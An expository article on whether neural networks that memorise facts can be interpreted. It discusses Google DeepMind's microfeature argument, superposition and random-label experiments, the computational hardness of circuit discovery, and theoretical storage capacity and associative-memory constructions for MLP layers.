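3. An irrelevant macrofeature does not explain the answer, and the combinations of microfeatures have no further meaning of their own.
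4. A circuit explanation breaks a computation into simple steps whose intermediate values mean something in terms of the task.
5. So pure memorisation has no circuit explanation, except the trivial one of writing out the whole table of inputs and outputs.

The words "before the lookup" matter because "plays basketball" is itself a relevant macrofeature, but the network has it only after finding the answer. Irrelevant macrofeatures do occur in practice. For example, Pythia carries "first name is George" through all five layers the team studied, simply because the residual stream preserves it.

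A table can represent any network with a finite set of inputs, including a network that has learned general rules. A classifier of handwritten digits, for instance, has an output for each of the 70,000 images in a standard collection. A neuron that detects vertical edges also has a table of responses to those images, but "detects vertical edges" is a far more useful description. Google DeepMind claims that no such alternative to the table exists for a neuron in a network that purely memorises.

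### Six names and three neurons

A made-up example shows what such a network could look like inside. Suppose we toss a coin to label each of six names "red" or "blue", and train a network with three neurons to remember the labels. The table gives each neuron's push towards red (positive) or blue (negative) for each name, relative to its average over the six names.

| Name | Label | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Total |
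|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Reed | red | 3 | −1 | 2 | 4 |
| Ben Shaw | blue | 1 | −3 | −1 | −3 |
| Cal Todd | blue | −2 | 1 | −3 | −4 |
| Dee Voss | red | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Eli Webb | red | −1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Fay York | blue | −3 | −1 | 2 | −2 |

The total has the right sign for all six names, although each neuron alone has the wrong sign for two of them. Neuron 1 pushes towards red for Ada Reed, Ben Shaw and Dee Voss, who have nothing in common, not even their label. It can be described exactly as 3 × is_Ada_Reed + 1 × is_Ben_Shaw − 2 × is_Cal_Todd and so on, but this only repeats the column.

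The numbers are also largely arbitrary, because training only has to get the signs of the totals right, and countless tables have the right signs. For example, moving 1 from neuron 1 to neuron 2 in Ada Reed's row changes what both neurons do but leaves the total at 4.

The Google DeepMind team also described the problem in terms of description length, the size of the shortest complete account of something. If $N$ names have random labels drawn from $K$ equally common options, then on average no account of the labels can be shorter than

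$$N \log_2 K \text{ bits}$$

For 1,500 athletes and three equally common sports, this comes to about 2,400 bits, or 300 bytes, in addition to the list of names. Two or three sentences of plain text take up as much space. The team had this table from the start, so the difficulty was in explaining how 50,000 neurons produce it, rather than in the table's length.

Description length is also a poor measure of readability. A network with one neuron per athlete would need a long description too, but every line would make sense. The team accepted this, but replied that using a neuron per athlete is very inefficient, and that there is no strong reason for training to produce a readable arrangement when a task has no structure to exploit. That is a reason to expect an unreadable network, but it does not prove that every network that memorises must be unreadable.

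### Networks trained only to memorise

Athletes' names carry some hints about their sport, so the Google DeepMind team also studied a cleaner case. It trained networks with one or two MLP layers to map pairs of integers to fixed random binary labels. The researchers knew all the data and could generate as much as they liked, but they found no sparse structure or meaningful intermediate states in these networks, which were no easier to interpret than Pythia.

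These experiments inspired the fourth post but do not appear in it. When a reader asked, the team said it had left them out because the results were all negative. Without the details, other researchers cannot tell how large the networks were or how thorough the search was. The result is still informative, because it means the failure to interpret Pythia cannot be blamed just on the model's size and messiness.

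Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, had reported something more encouraging from Anthropic eleven months earlier. They trained a tiny network to compress its input and then rebuild it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

The input $x$ has 10,000 features, each of which is zero 99.9% of the time, while $h$ has only two numbers. Henighan and colleagues trained on the same $T$ examples over and over, whereas earlier work with such networks had used an endless supply of new ones.

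When $T$ was small, the columns of $W$, which determine where each feature goes in the two-dimensional space, formed a messy scatter. But the vectors $h_i$ for the training examples formed a regular polygon, with one corner per example. The researchers measured how much of a dimension each example had to itself:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert h_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{h}_i \cdot h_j)^2}$$

Here $\hat{h}_i$ is $h_i$ scaled to length 1. The measure is 1 for an example at right angles to all the others and $2/T$ for the corners of a regular polygon, which matched the results. With thousands of examples, the network stopped storing individual examples and arranged five of the real features in a pentagon, largely ignoring the other 9,995. Between these two regimes, the geometry was hard to interpret and the error on new data rose before it fell, a pattern known as double descent.

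Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher who replicated the main results, found that the network switched to general features once each feature had appeared in the data about ten times. When he repeated one item five times in a dataset of 30,000 examples, the network gave that item its own direction alongside four general features, so memorised items and general features can share a space.

The network in this experiment looked senseless in terms of macrofeatures but was simple in terms of microfeatures. Saying that the examples sit at the corners of a regular polygon explains how the network stores them, and is much shorter than listing their positions. A network without macrofeatures can therefore still have a simple explanation.

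However, the task is easier than looking up facts. The network only has to rebuild its input, so it never has to attach an arbitrary label, and no layer of neurons combines two tokens. The researchers also chose sparse inputs of equal length because these gave the cleanest results. The integer-pair networks did have to combine two inputs and produce a random label, as a network must for names, and the Google DeepMind team found no such order in them. Henighan and colleagues called their account of memorisation "naive" and left open whether it applies to real models.

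More recent experiments on image classifiers tested how arbitrary a memorised solution is. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) replaced the labels of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones and trained 20 networks that differed in their random starting weights. The networks came to agree almost perfectly on the training photographs. On new photographs, they grew more confident as training went on but disagreed with each other more. Networks trained on the true labels disagreed little. As in the six-name table, much of the memorised solution depends on chance rather than on the labels, so an explanation of one memorising network may not apply to another.

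The same study also complicates the idea of a table with separate entries. If a network stored each photograph independently, the number of times it has to see a photograph should not depend on how many others there are. In fact it fell as the dataset grew. The number of passes through the data needed to reach 95% accuracy followed the curve

$$t_{95}(n) = a + \frac{b}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of photographs. For random labels $a$ was about 35 and $b$ about 75,000, which gives roughly 59 passes for 3,125 photographs and 36 for 50,000. Attri and Guth concluded that networks do not learn even arbitrary associations independently. A duller reading would also fit the curve. Multiplying by $n$ gives a total of $an + b$ presentations, which could be a one-off start-up cost of 75,000 followed by the same cost for every photograph. The value of $b$ was almost the same for true labels, random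 labels and images of random pixels, as it would be if it were a start-up cost.

### Real facts are not random labels

The most obvious objection is that few real facts are pure memorisation, as Google DeepMind acknowledged. The team compared many facts to English plurals, where adding "s" usually works but speakers have to memorise exceptions such as "children". Facts can also predict each other. For example, a player's team determines the league, so a model can store both together using less capacity than it would need to store them separately. In such cases relevant macrofeatures exist, and researchers can reasonably look for them inside the model.

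Some athletes' names hint at their sport, as the probes on the plain sum of name vectors showed. But the effective model was far more accurate than those probes, and memorisation presumably accounts for most of the difference. Rules of thumb therefore reduce the share of factual recall that the argument covers, but they don't rebut it for the rest.

They may not be easy to separate from the memorised part either. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) examined a vision model trained only on correct labels. One extra layer trained on the model's features could predict random labels for about 70% of the training images. Accuracy was almost zero with features from the model's first layer and rose with depth. So features abstract enough to support classification still carried information about individual images.

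A stronger objection is that the argument covers one fact per person, whereas a language model stores many facts about Michael Jordan. Suppose it stores $k$ facts about each of $N$ people. If it looks up each fact separately, it has to combine the first name and surname $N \times k$ times. If it first identifies the person, it has to combine them only $N$ times, and can then retrieve the facts with simple linear maps. "Is Michael Jordan" would then be an intermediate step with a clear meaning, even though it is a microfeature by the team's definition.

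The argument rules out relevant macrofeatures, but it does not rule out an internal value that represents one microfeature alone. To conclude that nothing inside the network is readable, one also has to assume that the network mixes its microfeatures together, which is a matter for experiments to settle. The weak correlations between neurons' effects on nine facts about Jordan suggest that Pythia does not recognise him with a few all-purpose neurons. They are less informative about whether it has a direction for him spread over many neurons.

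Whether "is Michael Jordan" is a microfeature also depends on what counts as an example. He appears once in a list of athletes, but a language model's training text mentions him in thousands of passages that continue in different ways, and recognising him helps to predict all of them. If each passage counts as an example, "is Michael Jordan" is a macrofeature, and giving it its own representation would help the model reduce its training loss.

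Another objection is that an explanation can describe how storage is organised without giving a meaning to each internal value. A hash table, for example, stores each item at a position computed by scrambling its name. Nobody can say what position 4,817 means, but anyone who knows the scrambling rule and what happens when two items are assigned the same position understands how the table works.

Google DeepMind considered an explanation of this kind, based on bagging, a machine-learning method in which many weak classifiers vote. Each neuron would classify the sport poorly, but the neurons would make different mistakes, so their sum would be reliable. The six-name table works this way, since each neuron classifies four names correctly and no two neurons misclassify the same name. If 101 neurons were each right two-thirds of the time and made independent errors, a majority vote would be right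 more than 99.9% of the time. The hypothesis can be tested, because it predicts that removing neurons at random should reduce accuracy gradually.

The team raised two doubts about this approach. They knew of no efficient way to search through hypotheses about how a model organises its storage, and they were not sure what anyone could do with a correct hypothesis if the intermediate values still had no meaning. The second doubt is about usefulness, so it does not support the claim that no explanation exists. A correct hypothesis could, for example, help predict what else would break when someone deletes a fact.

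Some researchers do not require explanations to be readable by humans. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI alignment theory, wants explanations that an algorithm can use to predict a network's behaviour. Its paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* informally claims that if a circuit has a very surprising property, some internal structure can explain why. A network that gives the correct randomly assigned label for each of 1,500 names has such a property, since a network with random weights would almost never do so. If the claim is true, an explanation may exist even for pure memorisation, but it may not be much shorter than the table, and a person may not be able to follow it.

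### Random strings and the question of why

Canary strings are the hardest case for these objections. They are random sequences of characters that people plant in documents to check later whether a model was trained on those documents. Some language models can reproduce them, though no rule of thumb or related fact helps a model produce a random string.

Even here, some intermediate steps could be meaningful. To recite a string of 32 characters, a model could first recognise which string it is in and then keep track of its position. Representing "in this canary string" would help with every character, much as representing "is Michael Jordan" helps with every fact about him. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) cites research that identified internal representations involved in starting and continuing memorised text, and other work that strengthened or weakened a model's behaviours by changing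 its representations. We might be able to tell from such a representation that a model is reciting, and perhaps what it is reciting, but not why the seventeenth character is a "c". The only explanation is that the character was a "c" in the training data, so the argument seems right about this last step.

One way to pursue that kind of answer is to use influence functions, which estimate how much a model's output would change if a given training example had counted for more or less. Google DeepMind suggested using them to move from asking how a network produces an answer to asking why it does. For a network trained on an explicit table, the result is trivial because the relevant example is the table entry itself. A language model learns facts from ordinary text, so identifying the passages from which it learned that Jordan plays basketball could be informative, but it wouldn't explain how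 the weights store that fact.

### How hard it is to find a circuit

Another argument for pessimism comes from computational complexity, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, turned common interpretability questions into precise problems about multilayer perceptrons. One is to find a circuit of at most $u$ neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on input $x$. The table shows the results for some of these problems when they concern specific, known inputs.

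| Question about a network | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Do some $u$ or fewer neurons suffice on their own for this output? | NP-complete |
| Can removing $u$ or fewer neurons change this output? | NP-complete |
| How many circuits of limited size suffice for this output? | #P-complete |
| Which circuit suffices, with at least one neuron it cannot do without? | Polynomial time |
| Which neurons fire strongly for all of these inputs and none of those? | Polynomial time |

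No one has found an algorithm for NP-complete problems whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. #P-complete problems, which involve counting solutions, are thought to be harder still. The task also becomes harder if the circuit must match the network on every input instead of just one input. Finding a small sufficient circuit stays hard even for networks with few layers, and Adolfi and colleagues proved that several standard kinds of approximation do not help.

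The last row matters most for facts. A researcher can look for a "Michael Jordan neuron" by running the network on texts that do and don't mention him and checking every neuron. This takes time but is not computationally hard, so complexity would not prevent researchers from finding such neurons if they exist.

These results also support a different claim from Google DeepMind's. They concern how hard it is to find a small circuit that may well exist, whereas the microfeature argument is that no meaningful circuit exists. Nor are they specific to memorisation, because they cover perceptrons in general, including those that have learned simple rules. Researchers have reverse-engineered some small networks of that kind.

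The hardness result also concerns the worst case. Assuming the standard conjectures, no efficient algorithm can handle every network, but the proofs rely on networks constructed to encode other hard problems, and trained networks may be easier. Engineers routinely solve large instances of SAT, the best-known NP-complete problem, because instances that arise in practice often have helpful structure. Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers could translate some circuit problems into SAT and use existing solvers. They also accept that trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier, although they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise.

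Researchers can also look for a circuit in which every component is essential, even if it isn't the smallest possible. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) searched trained vision models for circuits with mathematical guarantees. Their method places a copy of the circuit next to the full network and uses a verification program to prove that the two outputs stay close for every input in a small region. It then removes components one at a time for as long as the proof still holds. The number of checks this takes grows with the square of the number of components, which is manageable if each check is fast, but often it isn't. The experiments used standard models from the verification literature, not large language models. For language models, researchers use faster methods without such guarantees, such as the neuron-level search in *Scalable Circuit Learning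 for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026).

Even a guaranteed circuit may not be the only one. Hadad and colleagues give the example of a toy circuit with six components that takes two bits and outputs the second. One component gives the right output on its own. A separate pair also does, but only together. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports a similar problem in a small network trained to compute XOR (whether exactly one of two inputs is 1). An exhaustive search of the network found counterexamples to the idea that a network has a single correct mechanistic explanation.

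In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center likewise expects its methods to do much better on trained networks than worst-case bounds suggest. This is still only an expectation, and it depends on training leaving structure that an algorithm can use. The case for it is weakest for memorised facts. A network that has learned a rule probably contains some trace of the rule, but random labels give training no rule to learn, so any useful structure would have to come from how the network organises its storage.

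## Storage theory: how many facts weights can hold, and in what form

Theorists have studied how networks can organise memorised facts by using mathematics rather than examining trained models. They calculate how many facts a given number of weights can hold and construct weights that hold nearly that many. Their results help explain why single neurons in a fact-storing layer are hard to interpret, but also suggest that such a layer can have a short description.

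### What counts as storing a fact

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, define a fact set as a table that gives one value for every key, such as a capital for every country. Each key and each value has a vector. In a transformer, the key would be the vector that reaches an MLP layer once the model has read a name, and the value would be a direction for the answer. (A key here belongs to a fact, whereas in the key-value reading described earlier it is a neuron's input weights.) A network $g$ stores the table $f$ if its output for every key $k_i$ matches the right value better than any other value $v_j$:

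$$\langle g(k_i), v_{f(i)} \rangle > \langle g(k_i), v_j \rangle$$

The difference between the two sides is the decoding margin. Any positive margin gives the right answer when the key is exact, but if the margin is small, a slight disturbance to the key can make the answer wrong. The storage capacity of a type of network is the largest number of facts for which a given number of weights can store every possible table. The definition requires every table because some need hardly any weights, such as a table in which all the answers are the same.

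A counting argument limits this capacity. A network with $W$ weights of $b$ bits each has at most $2^{bW}$ different settings. If there are $F$ keys and $V$ possible values, there are $V^F$ different tables, and each needs a setting of its own. So $2^{bW} \ge V^F$, which gives

$$W \ge \frac{F \log_2 V}{b}$$

No design can do better than this. The bound treats the key and value vectors as given, so it doesn't count the resources needed to produce them.

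### The price of one neuron per fact

An MLP layer in Pythia 2.8B reads and writes vectors of 2,560 numbers and has 10,240 neurons. Each neuron has 2,560 input weights and 2,560 output weights, so the layer has about 52 million weights. For the table, we assume that each fact has one of 50,000 equally likely answers, which takes 15.6 bits to specify. The table compares storing one fact per neuron with storing 2 bits per weight, which experiments described below suggest trained models can reach, and 16 bits per weight, the most that weights in a common 16-bit format can hold.

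| Way of storing facts | Weights per fact | Facts in one layer |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron per fact | 5,120 | 10,240 |
| 2 bits per weight | 7.8 | 6.7 million |
| 16 bits per weight | 1 | 54 million |

If each neuron stored one fact, the layer would hold only about 1/650 of the number in the middle row. If each neuron instead supplied nine facts about one person, as many as the Google DeepMind team tested for Michael Jordan, the layer would still hold only about 92,000. At 2 bits per weight, the 2,400 bits of labels for the team's 1,500 athletes would fit into 1,200 weights, less than a quarter of the weights in a single neuron.

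In theory, a model can store facts in neurons that are individually readable. Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, constructed an MLP layer with three neurons for every possible pair of a subject and an answer. Each neuron has an obvious function, such as producing the answer when the subject and a matching relation are present. With 1,000 subjects and 1,000 answers, the layer needs three million neurons. Huang and colleagues chose this design to simplify their analysis of how models learn to use stored facts, and they noted that overlapping vectors would allow a much smaller layer.

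The counting argument doesn't rule out dedicated neurons in trained models. A model with spare capacity could use them, so the argument's force depends on how much of their capacity trained models use.

### Measured capacity

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, made the best-known measurement. They generated biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They trained GPT-2-style models only on these biographies, then calculated the fewest bits a model would need to store to predict them as well as it did. When each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, models of many shapes and sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter. (Parameters are a model's trainable numbers, nearly all of them weights.) When each fact appeared only 100 times, they stored about 1 bit per parameter.

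Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, so these models used about a quarter of the space that 8-bit weights offer. Rounding to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. Models with no MLP layers also stored close to 2 bits per parameter, so the 2-bit figure applies to a model's weights in general and cannot be used to tell which layers hold the facts.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter using different material. They trained small models, mostly under 20 million parameters, on strings of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each string contains 704 bits of information, and no string helps to predict another. The researchers measured how many fewer bits were needed to encode the strings with the help of a trained model. This reduction grew with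 the number of strings until it reached a ceiling that depended on the model's size. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so models store little in the extra 16 bits.

The two figures measure different quantities. Allen-Zhu and Li measured knowledge about named people, expressed in varied sentences, which models could also learn to use in answering questions, while Morris and colleagues measured the memorisation of exact sequences. Both figures come from the weights that training produced, so better weights might hold more.

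Ordinary language models probably store facts less densely than either figure suggests. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed in seven parts of useless text for every part of biography, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at 100 presentations. Real training text also mentions many facts far fewer than 1,000 times. But the conclusion about neurons would hold at much lower densities. Even at a hundredth of 2 bits per weight, a Pythia layer would hold more than six facts per neuron.

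Some evidence suggests that size limits what real models know. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 open-weight models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 questions about mostly obscure facts, such as the founding years of institutions. The share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count ($R^2 = 0.91$). Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, although they were much better at reasoning. This is what one would expect if better training methods cannot reduce the space that facts take up. However, the test doesn't measure bits per weight, and the amount and choice of training text also differ between large and small models.

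### Many facts in one matrix

Networks can hold more facts than neurons because facts can share weights. The simplest example is a linear associative memory, which is a single matrix built as a sum of outer products:

$$W = \sum_{i} v_{f(i)}\, k_i^{T}$$

The outer product $v k^T$ is a matrix that turns the key $k$ into a multiple of the value $v$. Building a memory this way is called the Hebbian rule because each weight grows when its input and output are active together.

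Take two facts, that the capital of France is Paris and that the capital of Japan is Tokyo. Let the key for France be $(1, 0)$ and the key for Japan $(0.6, 0.8)$. Both have length 1, and they overlap, with a dot product of 0.6. Let Paris be $(1, 0)$ and Tokyo $(0, 1)$. The memory is then

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

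| Key | Score for Paris | Score for Tokyo | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Japan | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 |

The score of 1 is the signal from the fact we asked for. The 0.6 is cross-talk from the other fact, which appears because the keys overlap. With thousands of facts, the cross-talk is a sum of thousands of small terms, some positive and some negative, which partly cancel. Recall works as long as the signal exceeds the remaining cross-talk.

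Keys at right angles would cause no cross-talk, but only $d$ of them fit into $d$ dimensions. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that with random, slightly overlapping keys and values, the number of facts can grow roughly as $d^2$, the number of weights in the matrix. This is another case of superposition, in which many facts share the same matrix.

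*MLPs are Hebbians* and the work of Nichani and colleagues study how capacity grows, while *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) gives the exact limit for a single matrix. That limit is $d^2 = 2n \log n$ for $n$ facts with different answers, whichever matrix one chooses. For $d = 2{,}560$, it is about 260,000 facts, a hundred times as many as keys at right angles would allow. The formula describes the limit of very large $d$, and matrices of the sizes that researchers can test hold somewhat more.

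Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, obtained the same limit with methods from statistical physics and examined how the best matrix achieves it. The Hebbian sum gives right answers high scores on average, but the scores vary so widely that some facts fail while others succeed by a wide margin. The best matrix raises each right answer just above the highest score its competitors are likely to reach, so all the margins are thin when the memory is full. The weights of this matrix are harder to describe than the Hebbian ones because they are not a sum with one equally weighted term per fact.

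### Memories made of neurons

An MLP layer can look up people by name, which a single matrix cannot do because of the problem of swapped names described earlier. The MLP layer can also store more than a single matrix.

In the MLP memory that Nichani and colleagues constructed, the input weights $w_r$ of each neuron $r$ are random. The output weights are

$$b_r = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i} v_{f(i)}\, h(w_r \cdot k_i)$$

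where $m$ is the number of neurons and $h$ is a fixed polynomial. (The full proof uses a refinement of this scheme.) Every neuron's output weights thus contain a contribution from every fact, and how large it is depends on the dot product between the fact's key and the neuron's random direction. When the layer adds up its neurons, the leakage from one fact to another depends on a power of the overlap between their keys instead of the overlap itself. In the example above, a square would reduce the cross-talk from 0.6 to 0.36, and a cube would reduce it to about 0.22.

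Nichani and colleagues then placed such a memory inside a one-layer transformer. Attention adds the vector for a subject to the vector for a relation, and the MLP layer maps the sum to the answer. The effective model of Pythia does the same kind of lookup, so there are known ways to build a layer that does it, but nobody has worked out how Pythia's layers do it.

The transformer could also store its facts in the attention weights. In experiments, small models reached 100% accuracy with different mixtures of attention and MLP parameters, as long as the total number of parameters was large enough. Capacity alone therefore gives no reason to expect facts in the MLP layers rather than the attention weights. This fits the fact that researchers have found more of them in attention in some model families.

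Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* that the guarantee for the MLP memory could fall short of the optimum by a factor on the order of $(\log F)^{11}$ for $F$ facts. For a million facts, that factor is more than a trillion, so the guarantee is of little use for networks of realistic size, although the construction itself performs much better than this. They also proposed a design that needed 5 to 150 times fewer parameters, in which a small MLP turns each key into a short code and a linear layer expands the code into the answer.

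Garcia and colleagues closed the gap in the theory with a simpler construction. It uses a gated MLP, a type common in current models though not in Pythia, in which each neuron multiplies two readings of its input. Both sets of input weights, $a_r$ and $g_r$, are random. Apart from scaling, the output weights are again a sum over all the facts:

$$b_r = \sum_i v_{f(i)}\,(a_r \cdot k_i)(g_r \cdot k_i)$$

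For an input $z$, neuron $r$ has the activity $(a_r \cdot z)(g_r \cdot z)$. Fact $i$ therefore contributes its value multiplied by $(a_r \cdot k_i)(a_r \cdot z)(g_r \cdot k_i)(g_r \cdot z)$. Averaged over random $a_r$, the product of the first two factors is $k_i \cdot z$, and the other two give the same, so the whole layer computes approximately

$$\mathrm{MLP}(z) \approx \sum_i v_{f(i)}\,(k_i \cdot z)^2$$

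A function that measures the similarity of two inputs in this way is a kernel, and the layer is a Hebbian memory that uses the squared dot product as its kernel. For random keys and values of equal length, Garcia and colleagues proved that the smallest margin satisfies

$$\gamma_{\min} \ge 1 - C\sqrt{\frac{F \log F}{m d}}$$

for some constant $C$. The 1 is the signal and the square root is the cross-talk. The margin stays positive as long as $md$, which is proportional to the number of weights, exceeds a fixed multiple of $F \log F$. The counting bound grows in the same way when there are as many possible answers as facts, so no design can improve on this growth rate. A better design could still need fewer weights by a constant factor, and with weights of limited precision the construction needs an additional logarithmic factor in bits.

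The constant factor is large. Garcia and colleagues also made a version that fits the input weights to the facts by least squares instead of drawing them at random. For the same number of facts, the construction by Nichani and colleagues needed 10 to 104 times as many parameters as this version, which in turn needed 6 to 10 times as many as an MLP trained by gradient descent. Training evidently finds a way to store facts in fewer parameters than the formula needs, but nobody has yet described how it does so.

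Inside a transformer, facts also need a margin well above zero, because attention mixes a little of the surrounding text into the key. Garcia and colleagues showed this by inserting MLPs of different widths, each trained on 2,048 facts, into a small transformer. The MLP alone gave every right answer as soon as its smallest margin became positive, but the whole transformer kept making mistakes until the margin was larger. Dugan and colleagues had already found a similar trade-off between how much an MLP stores and how well a transformer can use it, so a model has to leave some of its capacity unused.

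### Any MLP layer as a memory

Garcia and colleagues proved something more general, which concerns trained layers as well as constructed ones. Write an MLP layer as $\mathrm{MLP}(x) = B\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ lists the activities of the neurons and $B$ contains their output weights. Choose $F$ inputs $x_i$, record the layer's outputs $y_i$, and compute how the neurons' activities vary together:

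$$\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{F}\sum_i \phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^T, \qquad K(x, z) = \phi(x)^T\, \hat\Sigma^{-1} \phi(z)$$

Then, for every input $z$,

$$\mathrm{MLP}(z) = \frac{1}{F}\sum_i y_i\, K(x_i, z)$$

Since $y_i = B\phi(x_i)$, the average of $y_i\phi(x_i)^T$ is $B\hat\Sigma$, and multiplying by $\hat\Sigma^{-1}$ gives $B$. The layer's output for any input is therefore exactly a weighted sum of its outputs for the chosen examples, with weights given by $K$.

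The equation holds for any choice of examples, provided that $\hat\Sigma$ has an inverse. For a Pythia layer, that takes at least 10,240 examples, so the 1,500 athletes would not be enough. One could choose 20,000 words from cookery books, and the formula would still reproduce what the layer does at "Jordan". The formula doesn't identify the facts that the layer has learned or explain why the outputs are right. It also leaves all the complexity of the neurons inside $K$.

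The rewriting explains a layer only if the kernel $K$ is simple. In the constructed memory, $K$ is close to the squared dot product, so we can predict from the keys alone which facts will interfere with each other. If a trained layer's kernel were no simpler to describe than its neurons, the formula would still be true, but it would not help us understand the layer.

### Replacing a whole memory

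Garcia and colleagues edited the facts stored in a small transformer by replacing its MLP. They first trained an MLP on 16,384 pairs of books and authors, froze it, and trained a one-layer transformer around it on sentences such as "The author of 1984 is George Orwell". To change some of the facts, they trained a new MLP on the complete revised list and swapped it in without adjusting the rest of the model.

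They compared this with three established methods that make targeted changes to existing weights. The table gives the results after giving 10% of the books new authors. The score also accounts for accuracy on reworded prompts, and the last column shows how much worse the model became at predicting the other words, with 1 meaning no change.

| Method | Changed facts correct | Other facts still correct | Score | Effect on other words |
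|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP swapping | 99.8% | 99.9% | 0.999 | 1.02 |
| AlphaEdit | 48.2% | 76.6% | 0.550 | 1.01 |
| MEMIT | 0.4% | 99.5% | 0.005 | 1.00 |
| ROME | 83.4% | 0.1% | 0.003 | 2.41 |

The comparison favours swapping, which had the full list of facts to train on, and nobody has such a list for a real language model. The transformer was also purpose-built. It treats every title and every author as a single token, lacks the usual residual connections around attention and the MLP, and has a separate small component for ordinary wording, so the MLP holds little besides the facts. In a real model, the same layers also process grammar and everything else.

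Even so, the experiment shows that a person can precisely control stored facts without understanding a single neuron. This was possible because the researchers knew what the MLP receives, what it should return, and that nothing else depends on how it works inside. An MLP trained only to rank the right author first was perfect on its own but reached only about 90% accuracy inside the transformer, so the researchers trained the replacement to reproduce each author's whole vector.

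### Facts in the embeddings

The constructions so far treat the vectors for names as fixed and put the facts in the weight matrices. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) studied models that can also learn the vectors. Their task has $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, such as birthplace and occupation, and each relation assigns answers to the subjects at random.

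In their theoretical solution, a subject's embedding contains all $R$ of its answers, each in its own block of dimensions. A small MLP uses the relation in the prompt to let the right block through and suppress the others. The embedding needs a number of dimensions proportional to $R \log N$, so doubling the number of subjects adds only a fixed number of dimensions. The solution still obeys the counting bound, because $N$ embeddings of that size contain about $N R \log N$ numbers. The facts take up as much space as before, but they are all in the embedding table rather than the MLP.

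Ordinary training produced solutions of this kind. Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects with up to 16 relations. Models that could learn their embeddings memorised everything with 128 dimensions, whereas models with frozen random embeddings needed at least 512 dimensions for 16 relations. In the models with learned embeddings, one linear map per relation could read nearly all the answers from the embeddings of held-out subjects. With frozen embeddings, the maps did no better than chance.

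To test whether the MLP had memorised anything, the researchers froze the trained model and replaced all the facts with new random ones. They then calculated a new embedding for each subject so that the existing linear maps would read the new answers from it. The frozen MLP answered a substantial share of the new questions correctly. An MLP that had stored the old pairs of subjects and answers could not have done this, so this one had learned a general way to select the part of an embedding relevant to the relation.

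The errors of undersized models fit the same account. When the embeddings had too few dimensions for 16 relations, about 80% of the errors were correct answers to a different question about the same subject, compared with 0.4% expected by chance. Models with frozen embeddings made far fewer errors of this kind at similar accuracy.

No tool would find individual facts in the neurons of such an MLP, but a linear probe could easily read the embeddings. So when a layer is unreadable, the facts may be stored elsewhere.

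But a real model has no single embedding for Michael Jordan, because his name is two tokens. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the structure forms in the middle layers instead, and their probes of five pretrained models support this. For facts about people, the probes scored 0.44 on the embeddings and 0.69 at the best layer, where 1 means the right answer always ranks first. The best layers were typically 50% to 80% of the way through the model.

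The geometric account therefore fits how later attention heads in Pythia read the sport from the vector at "Jordan". It explains much less about how the early MLP layers produce that vector, the step the Google DeepMind team could not explain. Each account could be right about a different stage, with early layers working as an associative memory for names and later ones as selectors. The evidence for the selector in pretrained models is also weaker, because the probes show only that the answers are present, and the frozen-MLP experiment used a small model trained on artificial facts.

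### Unreadable neurons with a short recipe

An individual neuron in the memory that Garcia and colleagues constructed is hard to interpret. Its input weights are random, so the names that activate it most strongly have nothing in common, and its output weights mix every answer in the table. This fits the Google DeepMind team's description of a network that purely memorises.

Yet we understand the layer completely, because we can compute every output weight from one line of algebra, the list of facts and the random input weights. This description is longer than the table of facts, but only by the random numbers and a short formula. It predicts how the smallest margin shrinks as the number of facts grows, and the predictions closely matched the measured margins ($R^2 \ge 0.97$). We can also use it to delete a fact from the simplest version of the memory, by subtracting that fact's term from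 the output weights of every neuron. These uses are a counterexample to the team's doubt that anyone could do much with a correct account of storage if the intermediate values meant nothing.

Efficient storage also doesn't rule out every kind of readable neuron. The counting argument limits only the average number of facts per neuron. A neuron in a full Pythia layer would have to carry its share of several hundred facts, but these could in principle have something in common, as they may for the neuron that favours baseball players. A model could also devote a few whole neurons to very famous people and pack everyone else more tightly, but it could not give each of millions of facts its own neuron.

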